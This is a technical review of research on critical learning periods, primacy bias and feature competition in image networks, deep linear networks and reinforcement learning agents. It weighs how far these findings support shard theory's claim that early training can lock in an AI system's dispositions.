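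These networks were still able to change, since their weights kept moving when Golatkar and colleagues switched weight decay on or off, and they all fitted the training data perfectly. Two networks could finish training under the same loss function and still differ in their accuracy on new photographs because of what had happened in the first 50 epochs. This path dependence supports shard theory's general claim that early training can affect later generalisation. But one network was just more accurate than the other, whereas shard theory needs early training to decide between two dispositions that earn the same reward. Golatkar and colleagues got similar results with two schedules for lowering the learning rate. Their test with a constant rate was inconclusive because those networks made almost twice as many errors.

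Golatkar and colleagues' results also make Fisher information harder to interpret. Across their networks, the peak of its trace correlated with final accuracy (0.92), while the trace's final value had no clear relationship with accuracy. In the blur experiments, a higher trace had gone with worse accuracy. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, also found that a large trace early in training went with poor accuracy, in networks trained with small learning rates. Penalizing a large trace raised one network's accuracy on a set of small photographs from 54.7% to 60.0%, even with a well-chosen learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues suggest that the trace can be either too high or too low. Whether or not they are right, we cannot tell from its level how much a network can still learn.

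### Locating the end of the period

Finding the end of a critical period by experiment can take hundreds of training runs. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each. Every network started with three randomly altered copies of each photograph per epoch, and the researchers cut this to one copy at a different epoch for each network. Keeping the extra copies beyond epoch 24 brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

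They then looked for a sign of this point that would be visible within a single run. Their method compares the current weights θᵢ with the random starting weights θ₀:

distance = 1 − (θ₀ · θᵢ) / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θᵢ‖)

The distance is 0 if the weights still point in their original direction and 1 if they are at right angles to it. It grows quickly at first and then levels off. Fukase and colleagues rescale both axes of the graph, fit a straight line to each stretch of five epochs, and consider the critical period over when the slope drops below 45 degrees. In the test network, this happened at epoch 24, matching the result of the 200 runs.

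The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose 45 degrees after looking at their initial experiments and had only one such set of runs to compare it with. On other collections of photographs, stopping the extra augmentation at the chosen point cut training time by between about half and two-thirds, and changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +1.0 percentage points.

The method finds when extra augmentation stops being worthwhile. A blur or a mistaken reward might have a different window, since weight decay and augmentation had different windows even in the same network in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments. Late training can also have a large effect. In one test, Fukase and colleagues cut the data to 1% after the critical period, then restored the full data for only the last of the 200 epochs, which raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

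### Networks with two sources of information

The image experiments closest to shard theory's passive mechanism use networks that can solve a task in two ways. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) cut each CIFAR-10 photograph into left and right halves and fed the halves into separate pathways that joined later in the network. They blurred the right half at first, then trained the network for 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

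To find out which half each unit in the last layer relied on, they held one half fixed while varying the other. If V_A is how much the unit's output varies when half A changes, and V_B is the same for half B, then the unit's score is

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A unit with variances of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, so it depends mostly on half A. In normal networks, most units scored near 0. After a long enough period of blur, almost all of them responded only to the half that had been sharp from the start. Accuracy fell much less than this would suggest, because half a photograph is often enough to recognise a ship.

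This looks like the "job security" that Turner expects an early shard to have. The left pathway already produced mostly correct answers, so little error remained to train the right one, even after its photographs became sharp. The experiment also shows that a network can keep an early reliance on one source of information while its overall score looks nearly normal. But the early blur also kept the right pathway from learning fine detail when it otherwise could have, so the experiment doesn't separate competition between the pathways from the ordinary effects of blur.

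Kleinman and colleagues used another deficit that avoids this problem. Both halves were sharp throughout, but at first they came from different photographs, and the network had to name the object in one half, chosen at random. When this lasted long enough, almost every unit ended up responding to only one half, even though the network then trained on matching halves. Again accuracy fell only a little. It fell much more in a task that requires both sources, in which a transformer had to identify human actions from two frames of the same video and the movement between the frames was an important clue. Seeing mismatched frames for 20 of its 120 training epochs lowered the transformer's final accuracy by up to 20% if those epochs came early.

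The damage did not appear under a different training objective. Kleinman and colleagues hid three-quarters of the patches in each pair of frames and trained the transformer to fill them in before teaching it to name the actions. It then showed no critical period. They think the competition disappears because each frame helps to reconstruct the other. However, this version also trained for 800 epochs and had a different learning rate, so the objective may not explain the result. If the objective was responsible, early lock-in may be weaker while an AI system is learning to predict missing data than in later training on labels or rewards. Language models start by learning to predict missing data, as does the network in the diamond story.

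These experiments also bear on the argument that order matters less in larger networks. Kleinman and colleagues found more damage in deeper networks, and mathematical models of linear networks help explain why. The researchers also point out that the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts no critical periods, which they take as a reason not to apply it to real networks. Their own networks were small by current standards, so although the results show that depth can strengthen the effect, they do not settle what happens when networks become very wide.

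### Replications and limits

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same pattern, with accuracy about one percentage point lower overall. It also tested many other faults at moderate severity and found that the size of the effect depended heavily on what the fault removed. Changes in brightness or colour saturation did no lasting harm. Fog, snow and most kinds of blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while pixelation and several kinds of noise lowered it by more.

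A larger experiment found almost no critical period. In *EfficientTrain*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and filtered out the fine detail for the first 150 of 300 epochs. The network reached 80.1% accuracy, against 80.3% for one that saw the originals throughout. With a milder filter, accuracy was slightly higher than with normal training. The filtering may not have been severe enough to cause a deficit, since a network trained only on filtered photographs still reached 78.3%, but the result shows that losing fine detail for half of training need not do lasting damage.

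*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, 2025) challenges Achille and colleagues more directly. Newborn babies see poorly and their sight sharpens gradually, so Raj and colleagues began training with heavily blurred photographs, reduced the blur in stages over the first 40 of 200 epochs, and kept mixing some blurred photographs into the later training. This schedule raised a ResNet-18's error on sharp photographs from 5.2% to 6.9%, but lowered its error on photographs degraded by noise, frost, fog and similar effects from 25.0% to 18.8%. They argue that early blur teaches networks to rely on overall shapes, which survive such damage better than fine textures do.

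Raj and colleagues' results show that a deficit can look harmful on one test and helpful on another, but they are weaker evidence that the early timing helped. When they instead blurred 20% of the photographs throughout training, the error on spoiled photographs was 18.0%, compared with 17.6% for their own method in the same set of runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from including blurred photographs in the training data at all. They also report that 20 epochs of blur followed by an abrupt change to sharp photographs left an error of 20%. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, but that explanation is hard to follow, because forgetting how to classify blurred photographs should not make a network worse at classifying sharp ones.

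### Reopening the period

The most important qualification to the original result is that the lasting damage almost disappeared when Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 as training switched from blurred to sharp photographs. The networks had started at that rate, and the normal schedule would have lowered it to about 0.0014 after 140 epochs of blur. Larger resets worked better than smaller ones. Setting the rate to 0.001 after only 20 or 40 epochs made the damage worse, because the rate would still have been much higher under the normal schedule.

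This also explains why training at a constant learning rate of 0.001 did not rule out the learning rate as a cause. The damage lasts when the weight updates after the deficit are too small to undo it. As in the animal experiments, the damage is permanent only under ordinary later training.

Raising the learning rate also helps networks recover from a different kind of poor start. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) trained networks on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. These networks did worse on new photographs than networks trained on all the data from the start, even when the first stage lasted only five to ten passes through the data. Making the networks wider or deeper did not remove the gap, but a learning rate ten times larger in the second stage reduced it substantially. Berariu and colleagues suggest that a network which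 already ignores irrelevant details gets less varied gradients, so it explores fewer solutions before settling on one, and that larger steps restore some of that exploration. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* also recommends raising the effective learning rate (the learning rate adjusted for the size of the weights) to help networks overwrite features they learned early.

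Berariu and colleagues also tried resetting some layers to new random weights, a remedy that reinforcement learning researchers use too. They had to reset the upper layers to close the gap, and keeping the lower layers did not speed up training.

These results are encouraging for someone who wants to remove an unwanted early disposition, but a higher learning rate changes everything in the network, including whatever is worth keeping. It may also work less well on a narrow fault. Pawlak blurred the early photographs of only some classes and found that the finished networks often mistook objects from the other classes for members of the blurred ones. Overall accuracy could remain high despite these errors, and Pawlak reports that raising the learning rate helped less than when every class was blurred.

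## Mathematical models of how early learning suppresses later learning

Image networks are too complicated for anyone to work out exactly why early training has lasting effects on them, so some theorists study networks simple enough to describe with a few equations. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) found critical periods in such networks even with a constant learning rate.

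### Deep linear networks

In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear function. Its layers together amount to a single multiplication, so it can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently. With one weight per layer, the output of a two-layer network is w₂w₁x. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so learning is slow when both weights are near zero. It speeds up as the weights grow and slows down again as the error disappears.

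These networks are solvable because their task splits into independent parts. Each part turns one pattern in the input into one pattern in the output with a certain strength, called a singular value. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small and aligned with these patterns, the network learns each part separately. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the whole course of learning. In a two-layer network, the learned strength a of a part with true strength s follows

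a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength and t is training time, measured so that the learning rate drops out. From a₀ = 0.01, a part with a true strength of 4 is half learned at t = 0.75, and a part with a true strength of 1 at t = 2.3. The network learns the strongest regularities in its data first.

### Two competing pathways

Kleinman and colleagues built a network with two pathways, A and B, which receive the same input and add their outputs. They imposed a deficit by temporarily freezing B's weights, much as an experimenter might close one of a kitten's eyes.

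In one simulation, each pathway had four layers and the deficit lasted 150 epochs. When the deficit began at the start of training, A learned every feature and B learned none. When it began at epoch 400, A took over only the four weakest features, which neither pathway had learned yet, and the two pathways shared the rest equally. When it began at epoch 750, it had almost no effect. The results were similar in networks with nonlinear units.

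Another simulation copied a 1972 experiment by Guillery, who closed one of a kitten's eyes and damaged a small area of the retina in the other. The closed eye later learned to see only in the region that the damaged area would have covered. Kleinman and colleagues froze B for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from A. B then learned only that feature, so it had kept its plasticity. It failed to learn the other features because A already supplied them.

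In the experiments with two intact pathways, the early deficit permanently changed which pathway carried each feature, but the complete network always learned the correct output.

### How depth turns a head start into dominance

A small example shows where this dominance comes from. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1, and both always match the target. Each feature has its own pathway of D layers with one weight per layer, and all the weights in pathway i have the same value, wᵢ. The pathway multiplies its feature by the strength sᵢ = wᵢ^D, so the network is correct when s₁ + s₂ = 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are tiny, each weight changes at the rate

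dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ^(D−1) (1 − s₁ − s₂)

because the pathway's other D − 1 weights multiply its effect on the output. All D weights change together, so the strength changes at the rate

dsᵢ/dt = D wᵢ^(D−1) · dwᵢ/dt = D sᵢ^(2−2/D) (1 − s₁ − s₂)

The error term is the same for both pathways. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

ds₁/ds₂ = (s₁/s₂)^(2−2/D)

Now suppose the strengths start at 0.1 and 0.01, perhaps because a deficit froze the second pathway for a while. At depth 1 the exponent is 0, so both strengths grow at the same speed and stay 0.09 apart. They stop growing when they sum to 1, at about 0.55 and 0.45. At depth 2 the exponent is 1, so the first strength grows ten times as fast as the second. Their ratio stays at 10 to 1, and they end at about 0.91 and 0.09.

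At depth 3 the exponent is 4/3, and the first strength initially grows about 22 times as fast as the second. Integrating the equation shows that s₂^(−1/3) − s₁^(−1/3) stays at its starting value of 2.49. The only strengths that satisfy this and add up to 1 are about 0.98 and 0.02.

With enough layers, even a tiny head start leads to dominance:

| Depth | Final strengths from 0.1 and 0.01 | Final strengths from 0.011 and 0.010 |
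|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
| Very deep | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.90 and 0.10 |

A weight in a strong pathway receives a larger gradient because the pathway's other weights amplify its effect on the output. In networks with more than two layers, this makes the stronger pathway grow faster even in proportion to its size. The shared error then disappears before the weaker pathway has learned much. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes this as a race in which one pathway learns the whole task if it finishes before the other begins.

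*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) introduced the two-pathway equations, and its results also bear on the argument that order matters less in larger networks. With no deficit, an infinitely wide network shares every feature equally between its pathways, because the random differences in their starting weights average out. In a network of finite width, small differences remain and depth amplifies them. Width therefore removes chance head starts, but not necessarily one created by early training. Kleinman and colleagues found strong effects of early deficits using equations that Shi and colleagues had derived for wide networks.

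### When the early feature stops predicting the target

Suppose the target now changes so that it always matches the second feature and has no relation to the first. The equations become

ds₁/dt = −D s₁^(3−2/D)

ds₂/dt = D s₂^(2−2/D) (1 − s₂)

The first feature's strength can only shrink, and the second's grows until it reaches 1. At depth 3, with starting strengths of 0.98 and 0.02, the second feature reaches 0.95 at about t = 3.7. A pathway starting from the original 0.01 would reach that strength at t = 4.8, so the earlier suppression has not made the second pathway any worse at learning. In this model, suppression lasts only while the early feature keeps fitting the signal.

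However, the early feature still has a strength of 0.13 when the second reaches 0.95. It fades more slowly as it gets weaker, and at t = 37 its strength is about 0.02.

An early feature lasts much longer when it is nearly as good as its rival, though the rival still replaces it in the end. Suppose the first feature matches the target in a fraction p of cases and the second always does. Once the network relies on the first feature, the error left for the second to learn from is 4p(1 − p) times its normal size. For p = 0.99 this is about 0.04, so the second feature takes roughly 25 times as long to grow. For p = 0.999 it takes about 250 times as long.

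The model therefore supports both Turner's expectation of a long delay and Chan's expectation of eventual replacement, unless the feature fits the signal perfectly, in which case it is never replaced. Which expectation matters more in practice depends on how long training lasts.

Weight decay would make suppression harder to reverse. In pathways with three or more layers, it shrinks the unused pathway towards zero, while the dominant one holds steady because updates from the remaining error offset the decay. If the unused pathway's strength had fallen to 0.0001 before the target changed, it would not reach 0.95 until about t = 22. This slow recovery could make competition between features look like a loss of plasticity.

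Reversing a feature's meaning can also stall learning. If the target becomes the exact opposite of the first feature, that feature's strength must pass through zero to become negative. In the worked example, every weight in the feature's pathway reaches zero at the same time, so no gradient remains to push the strength below zero. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) prove in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* that a two-layer network trained on one task can still reach the best solution to another, but their conditions exclude an exact reversal. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds that under an exact reversal, the reversed part of the network decays to zero.

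This obstacle depends on all the layers being perfectly balanced. In the wide networks of Shi and colleagues, the last layer can change sign while the others stay well away from zero. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) argues that a trained network should learn the reverse of its task faster than a new one, since it already has the right features and only needs to change how it reads them out. This is consistent with how easily image networks recovered from permuted labels.

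### Lasting damage from incomplete data

Kleinman and colleagues used a single pathway and a matrix completion task to produce lasting damage to performance. In matrix completion, the network is given some of the numbers in a table and has to fill in the rest. This is possible when the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of its entries. For example, a table of film ratings might depend mostly on how much each viewer likes comedy, action and romance.

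Each table had 100 rows and 100 columns, and the network normally trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. It trained first on a table of rank 10 and then, for 30,000 epochs, on a table of rank 5. A long first stage made the network permanently worse at filling in the missing entries of the second table, and the damage was greater in deeper networks. The damage did not occur if the first table had rank 2 or 5, or if the first stage ended before the network had learned many patterns.

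The damage also disappeared when the network trained on 3,000 or 4,000 entries. A two-by-two table shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose the network trains on three of the entries, all equal to 1. If one pattern generates the whole table, the fourth entry must also be 1. A deep network that starts from very small weights tends to find this simple answer. But if earlier training has left the network with 1, 1, 1 and 5, it already fits the three training entries, so the loss is zero and there is no gradient to remove the 5. Adding the fourth entry to the training data would correct it.

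A single-layer network showed no such damage, but only because it performed poorly even when trained from scratch. It adjusts each entry separately, so training on the observed entries doesn't help it predict the missing ones. Trained from scratch on the rank-5 table, it had an average squared error of 0.795 per entry, compared with 0.0001 for a three-layer network. Depth lets a network generalise from incomplete data, but it also lets early training interfere with that generalisation.

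Even training first on part of the right data could harm a network's final performance. Networks trained on 1,000 entries of a table and then on 1,500 entries of the same table ended up performing worse than networks trained on all 1,500 from the start. Berariu and colleagues found a similar effect in image networks trained first on half of the photographs.

Judging by their performance on its training data, these networks had learned the second task, so the damage is a form of path dependence. If values behave the same way, early dispositions are most likely to survive in situations that later training never tests. A developer might see perfect behaviour throughout later training and still find the old disposition elsewhere. The remedy in this model is broader data, which fits Chan's view that varied tasks remove early values.

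### Gradient starvation

Turner uses the term "gradient starvation" to explain the diamond concept's "job security". The term first appeared in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

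With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive if the network is right and increases with its confidence in the correct class. The size of the gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.007 at m = 5. Once one feature lets the network classify an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes very little to learning any other feature.

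Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data, and let zⱼ* be the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

One feature starves another if making the first stronger in the data leaves the network responding less to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when there are two classes and the features overlap slightly across the training examples. The proof also assumes weight decay and a network so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its weights.

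Turner claims that the diamond concept holds back other concepts because the agent learned it first, but the theorem concerns a concept's strength rather than when it was learned. Under the theorem's assumptions, the loss has a single minimum, so a fully trained network would end up in the same place regardless of the order of its training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also points out that the theorem does not explicitly show gradients shrinking as training proceeds. If some alien concept predicted reward more strongly than diamonds did, the theorem would suggest that it starves the diamond concept.

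The two-pathway model is therefore a better basis for Turner's argument. In that model, early learning decides which of two equally good features dominates. But a rival feature that predicts the reward better can still take over, which is the outcome Turner hopes to avoid.

Pezeshki and colleagues studied competition between features that are all present from the start. In one experiment, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits' colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. An ordinary network relied on colour and scored 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

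Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident. The score on coloured digits rose to 68.4%. The network still learned to use colour, but it also learned shape, and it usually followed shape when the two conflicted. A similar penalty might help developers who worry that an early disposition is blocking a better one, because it leaves some error to train the better one.

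*Complexity Matters* (2024) found, however, that networks kept misleading features even after fully learning the correct ones. The networks learned the two in separate subnetworks, and retraining the last layer could stop them from relying on the misleading features. The paper also found that simple or strong misleading features slow the learning of the correct ones.

### Step size and later theories

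The worked example assumes infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that large steps can undo a pathway's dominance. Gradient descent can settle at a low point of the loss only if the ground there does not curve too sharply. The curvature has to be below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the worked example the curvature at a solution is

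D (s₁^(2−2/D) + s₂^(2−2/D))

At depth 3, this is 2.93 when the strengths are 0.98 and 0.02, and 2.38 when they are equal. A learning rate above about 0.68 therefore prevents the network from settling where the first feature dominates.

According to Kim and Lee, such a network first develops a dominant pathway as usual, then begins to oscillate. The oscillations gradually shift strength to the weaker pathway until the curvature is low enough for the network to settle. They saw the same pattern in small nonlinear networks. This may be one reason raising the learning rate helped image networks recover from early blur. But steps that are too large disrupt this process, and steps that rebalance the strongest features can leave weaker ones in a single pathway.

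Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found a comparable effect of step size in image networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights of different scales. At a low learning rate, accuracy on new photographs ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on that scale, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs barely narrowed the gap. A standard training recipe with a higher learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation removed it completely. The scale of random weights is very different from a learned disposition, but the result suggests that what persists under tiny steps may not persist in practice.

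Other recent work examines which features prevail. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the race between pathways to networks with a common type of nonlinear unit, and finds that the fastest shared pathway wins. This result favors Turner's diamond shard, which contributes to every task. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that networks learn simple features when data are scarce and switch to complex ones once the improvement in prediction justifies the added complexity. Their experiments followed the predicted sequence. If they are right, a crude early disposition could be displaced simply because the network has seen more data.

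A network can fit its training data without learning the intended rule even when no misleading feature competes with that rule. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that fitting noise can also cause this problem.

### Agents that choose their own data

All of these models learn from a fixed stream of data, but an agent in training creates some of its own data through its actions. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the effect of this difference in a very simple case. An agent faces two situations and has two possible actions, and a different action earns the reward in each situation. The agent uses some of the same weights in both situations, so learning one interferes with learning the other.

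If J is the probability of choosing the right action in a situation, labelled training gives a gradient proportional to 1 − J. Reinforcement learning gives one proportional to J(1 − J), because the agent learns from the reward only when it chooses the right action. At J = 0.01, the reinforcement learning gradient is 100 times smaller. An agent that masters one of two situations first can therefore take a long time to make progress on the other, and may even get worse at it in the meantime. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of situations to eight, the successive delays grew exponentially.

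These delays disappeared when the agent chose its actions at random during training, or when it learned from labels. Even without those changes, the only stable end point was mastery of both situations. But the equations average over infinitely many attempts. A real agent makes a limited number of attempts, and if it almost never tries the better action, training may end before it learns that the action is better.

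The models also leave out reflection. An agent that actively protected its values, as Turner expects a capable agent to do, could keep an early disposition past the point where these equations predict its replacement. They do not include later skills that depend on an early feature, and such skills might make that feature harder to remove.

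## Reinforcement learning agents and the weight of first experiences

An agent that never tries a better action can seem permanently limited by its early learning, even when its weights could still change. To show that early training damaged the agent's ability to learn, an experimenter has to rule out a lack of good data. The best-known experiments on agents' first experiences do this fairly well, though researchers still disagree about what went wrong inside the agents.

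### Replay buffers and heavy priming

Many reinforcement learning agents store past experiences in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, the action the agent took, the reward and the situation that followed. The training program repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer and updates the network on them. The replay ratio is the number of updates per step the agent takes in its environment. DQN, an early agent for Atari video games, makes one update for every four steps, and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a common agent for simulated robots, makes one per step (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). With a higher ratio, the agent learns more from each experience, which helps when experience is slow or expensive to collect.

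A buffer that keeps everything gives old experiences more weight than new ones. At step t it holds t experiences, so each has a 1/t chance of filling any given place in a batch. With u updates per step and batches of size b, the program draws an experience from step k about

u · b · ln(T/k)

times by step T. With one update per step, batches of 256 and a million steps, it draws an experience from step 100 about 2,360 times and one from step 500,000 about 180 times. Doubling the replay ratio doubles both numbers.

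Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents have a primacy bias, meaning that they overfit their first experiences and learn less from later ones as a result. They compare such an agent to a guitarist who spends many nights practising a passage with awkward fingering. A friend demonstrates an easier way, but the guitarist keeps falling back on the old one in rehearsals.

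In their first experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case of the problem. They trained a SAC agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated it 100,000 times on those points and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

The damaged agent failed mainly because of its weights, rather than because it behaved too badly to collect useful data. Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent of the same design. The fresh agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. It also collected new data of its own, so the experiment doesn't show that the old buffer was enough by itself. But the failing agent had all of the data in that buffer too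 and could not learn from it.

### Resets

If the fault is in the weights, replacing them should help. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of an agent's layers to new random values but kept the replay buffer. Performance collapsed after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, because the agent could relearn from its stored experience. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly.

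Resets raised the interquartile mean, which is the average score across all runs after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, so that a few extreme runs do not distort the result. For SPR, an agent tested on 26 Atari games, this mean rose from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. For SAC on simulated robots, it rose from 501 to 656 out of a possible 1,000.

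Resets brought no major benefit to a simulated cheetah that already ran well, but they helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid improve past the level where each had been stuck. Resets also helped more at high replay ratios, more than doubling SAC's performance at 32 updates per step.

That pattern is consistent with agents overfitting early data, but also with any other fault that builds up with the number of updates. A reset discards everything in the layers it touches, so we can't tell from its success which fault it fixed. Nikishin and colleagues also found failures that do not look much like overfitting. In one task, an agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from them. In another, an agent's predictions of future reward became enormous and had not come back down after hundreds of thousands of steps. Resets solved both problems.

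### Runaway value estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, think that runaway predictions explain much of the primacy bias. A SAC agent has an "actor" network that chooses actions and a "critic" network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. (Researchers call these estimates values, but they are predictions of reward and have little to do with values in the sense of shard theory.) Training pulls each estimate towards

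r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action that the actor would now choose there. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less.

The critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates. If the agent has never tried a′ in that situation, no data corrects an estimate that is too high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. But if the critic rates untried actions 2% higher than the ones in the buffer, each round of training multiplies its estimates by about 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, ignoring the reward itself. After 1,000 rounds they are about 17,000 times as large.

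Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment with a simulated finger that has to spin an object. Their agents collected 1,000 data points and then trained on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times. Agents primed for longer had higher value estimates and took longer to start learning afterwards, but they could still learn. Nikishin and colleagues saw no recovery at all, possibly because they used a different task and a tenth as much early data.

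The critic's estimates were badly wrong even for the actions in the buffer. A critic that had only overfitted its early data would predict those correctly and fail elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues suspected that untried actions started the problem, so they added a penalty that kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer during priming. The estimates still grew, but much less. The researchers think momentum in the optimiser, which carries the direction of past updates into new ones, makes the growth worse.

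Their remedy changes one line of the critic's code. The critic divides φ, the list of features that reaches the last layer, by its length ‖φ‖. The result always has length 1, so only the last layer can make the estimates large. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change began to learn immediately.

This is the best evidence against the original explanation. The modified agent had trained on its first data as many times as the others, so repetition alone did not cause the failure. But the change was in place during priming, so the result shows how to prevent the damage, not how to repair it.

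The timing of divergence also counts against a special role for first experiences. When Hussing and colleagues trained agents normally at 32 updates per step, the value estimates diverged at arbitrary points in training, not just at the start. They suggest that divergence depends on how much of the range of situations and actions the data covers. Early data usually covers little of that range, which would make an agent vulnerable early on without giving its first experiences lasting influence.

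Value divergence explains only part of the problem. Across 15 tasks, modified agents with eight updates per step did about as well on average as ordinary agents with resets and 32 updates per step. But adding resets to the modified agents at 32 updates per step improved them further. Hussing and colleagues attribute some of the remaining trouble to poor exploration and to faults in the actor, which their change does not address.

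### Features inherited from early data

A third explanation is closer to shard theory's claim about early dispositions. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl and colleagues, whose work on wrongly labelled photographs appeared above, proposed that a network tends to reuse features it already has, which they call "legacy features", instead of learning better ones.

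On this hypothesis, early features should do the most harm when they are fairly useful for the later data but not ideal. Igl and colleagues tested this by training image networks for 700 epochs on partly faulty CIFAR-10 data and then for 800 epochs on the correct data. They varied the proportion of faulty data to produce better or worse early features. They measured how useful these features were by freezing them and training only a new last layer on the correct data.

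Features that gave only about 30% accuracy on this measure did little harm to the finished network, while features that gave about 60% markedly reduced its accuracy. If the early training had damaged the network's ability to learn, the worst data should have done at least as much harm. It seems more likely that a half-useful feature survives because it removes much of the error that would otherwise train a better one, as in the two-pathway model.

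Igl and colleagues then trained a new student network to copy a damaged teacher network's answers on the training photographs. The student never saw the true labels, yet it classified new photographs about as well as a network trained normally. So the teacher's answers on its training data were fine, and the problem was in how it produced them.

The same method helps reinforcement learning agents. Igl and colleagues periodically trained a fresh network to copy the current agent, then continued training the copy. This improved performance in a game where the agent finds its way through a series of rooms, especially when there were many rooms. It also improved average scores on unseen levels of several video games. In the game *Climber*, the copies did better on new levels without doing better on the training levels, which suggests they had better features. These results are less direct evidence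 than those on photographs, because an agent's actions also change the data it trains on.

Copying of this kind could be used to test what early training leaves behind. A disposition that affects an agent's behaviour in its training situations should pass to the student, which learns to imitate that behaviour. A disposition that appears only in unusual situations might be lost, since the student could reproduce the training behaviour without it.

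### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) still uses the original explanation, describing primacy bias as overfitting to earlier experiences, and so do Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*. Falzari and Sabatelli tracked the trace of the Fisher information, the measure that Achille and colleagues used for image networks. In a SAC agent controlling a four-legged robot, the trace rose steeply and then fell, which they interpret as the agent memorising its first experiences and then locking them in.

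They tried to prevent this by regularly adding random noise to the weights, with more noise for those that mattered less to the current batch. The four-legged robot's score rose from about 650 to 850, compared with 780 for resets, and a humanoid's rose from 95 to 150, compared with 120. The method also avoided the sudden drops in performance that follow resets. But the better scores do not show that the agent had forgotten its early experiences, because noise may also counter other faults, including runaway value estimates. And the Fisher information of an image network rises and falls in much the same way during successful training.

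In their survey, Klein and colleagues doubt that high replay ratios are the main cause of plasticity loss, because DQN-type agents also lose plasticity on some Atari games at ordinary ratios. They think the main cause is probably the constant change in an agent's data and training targets, and that high ratios make the loss worse.

The largest recent comparison supports Hussing and colleagues. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, analysed 612 training runs on simulated robots. In some runs with the cheetah robot, agents kept learning even though more than three-quarters of the critic's units had become dormant, or almost inactive, which many researchers treat as a sign of lost plasticity. In the runs that failed, the value estimates grew quickly.

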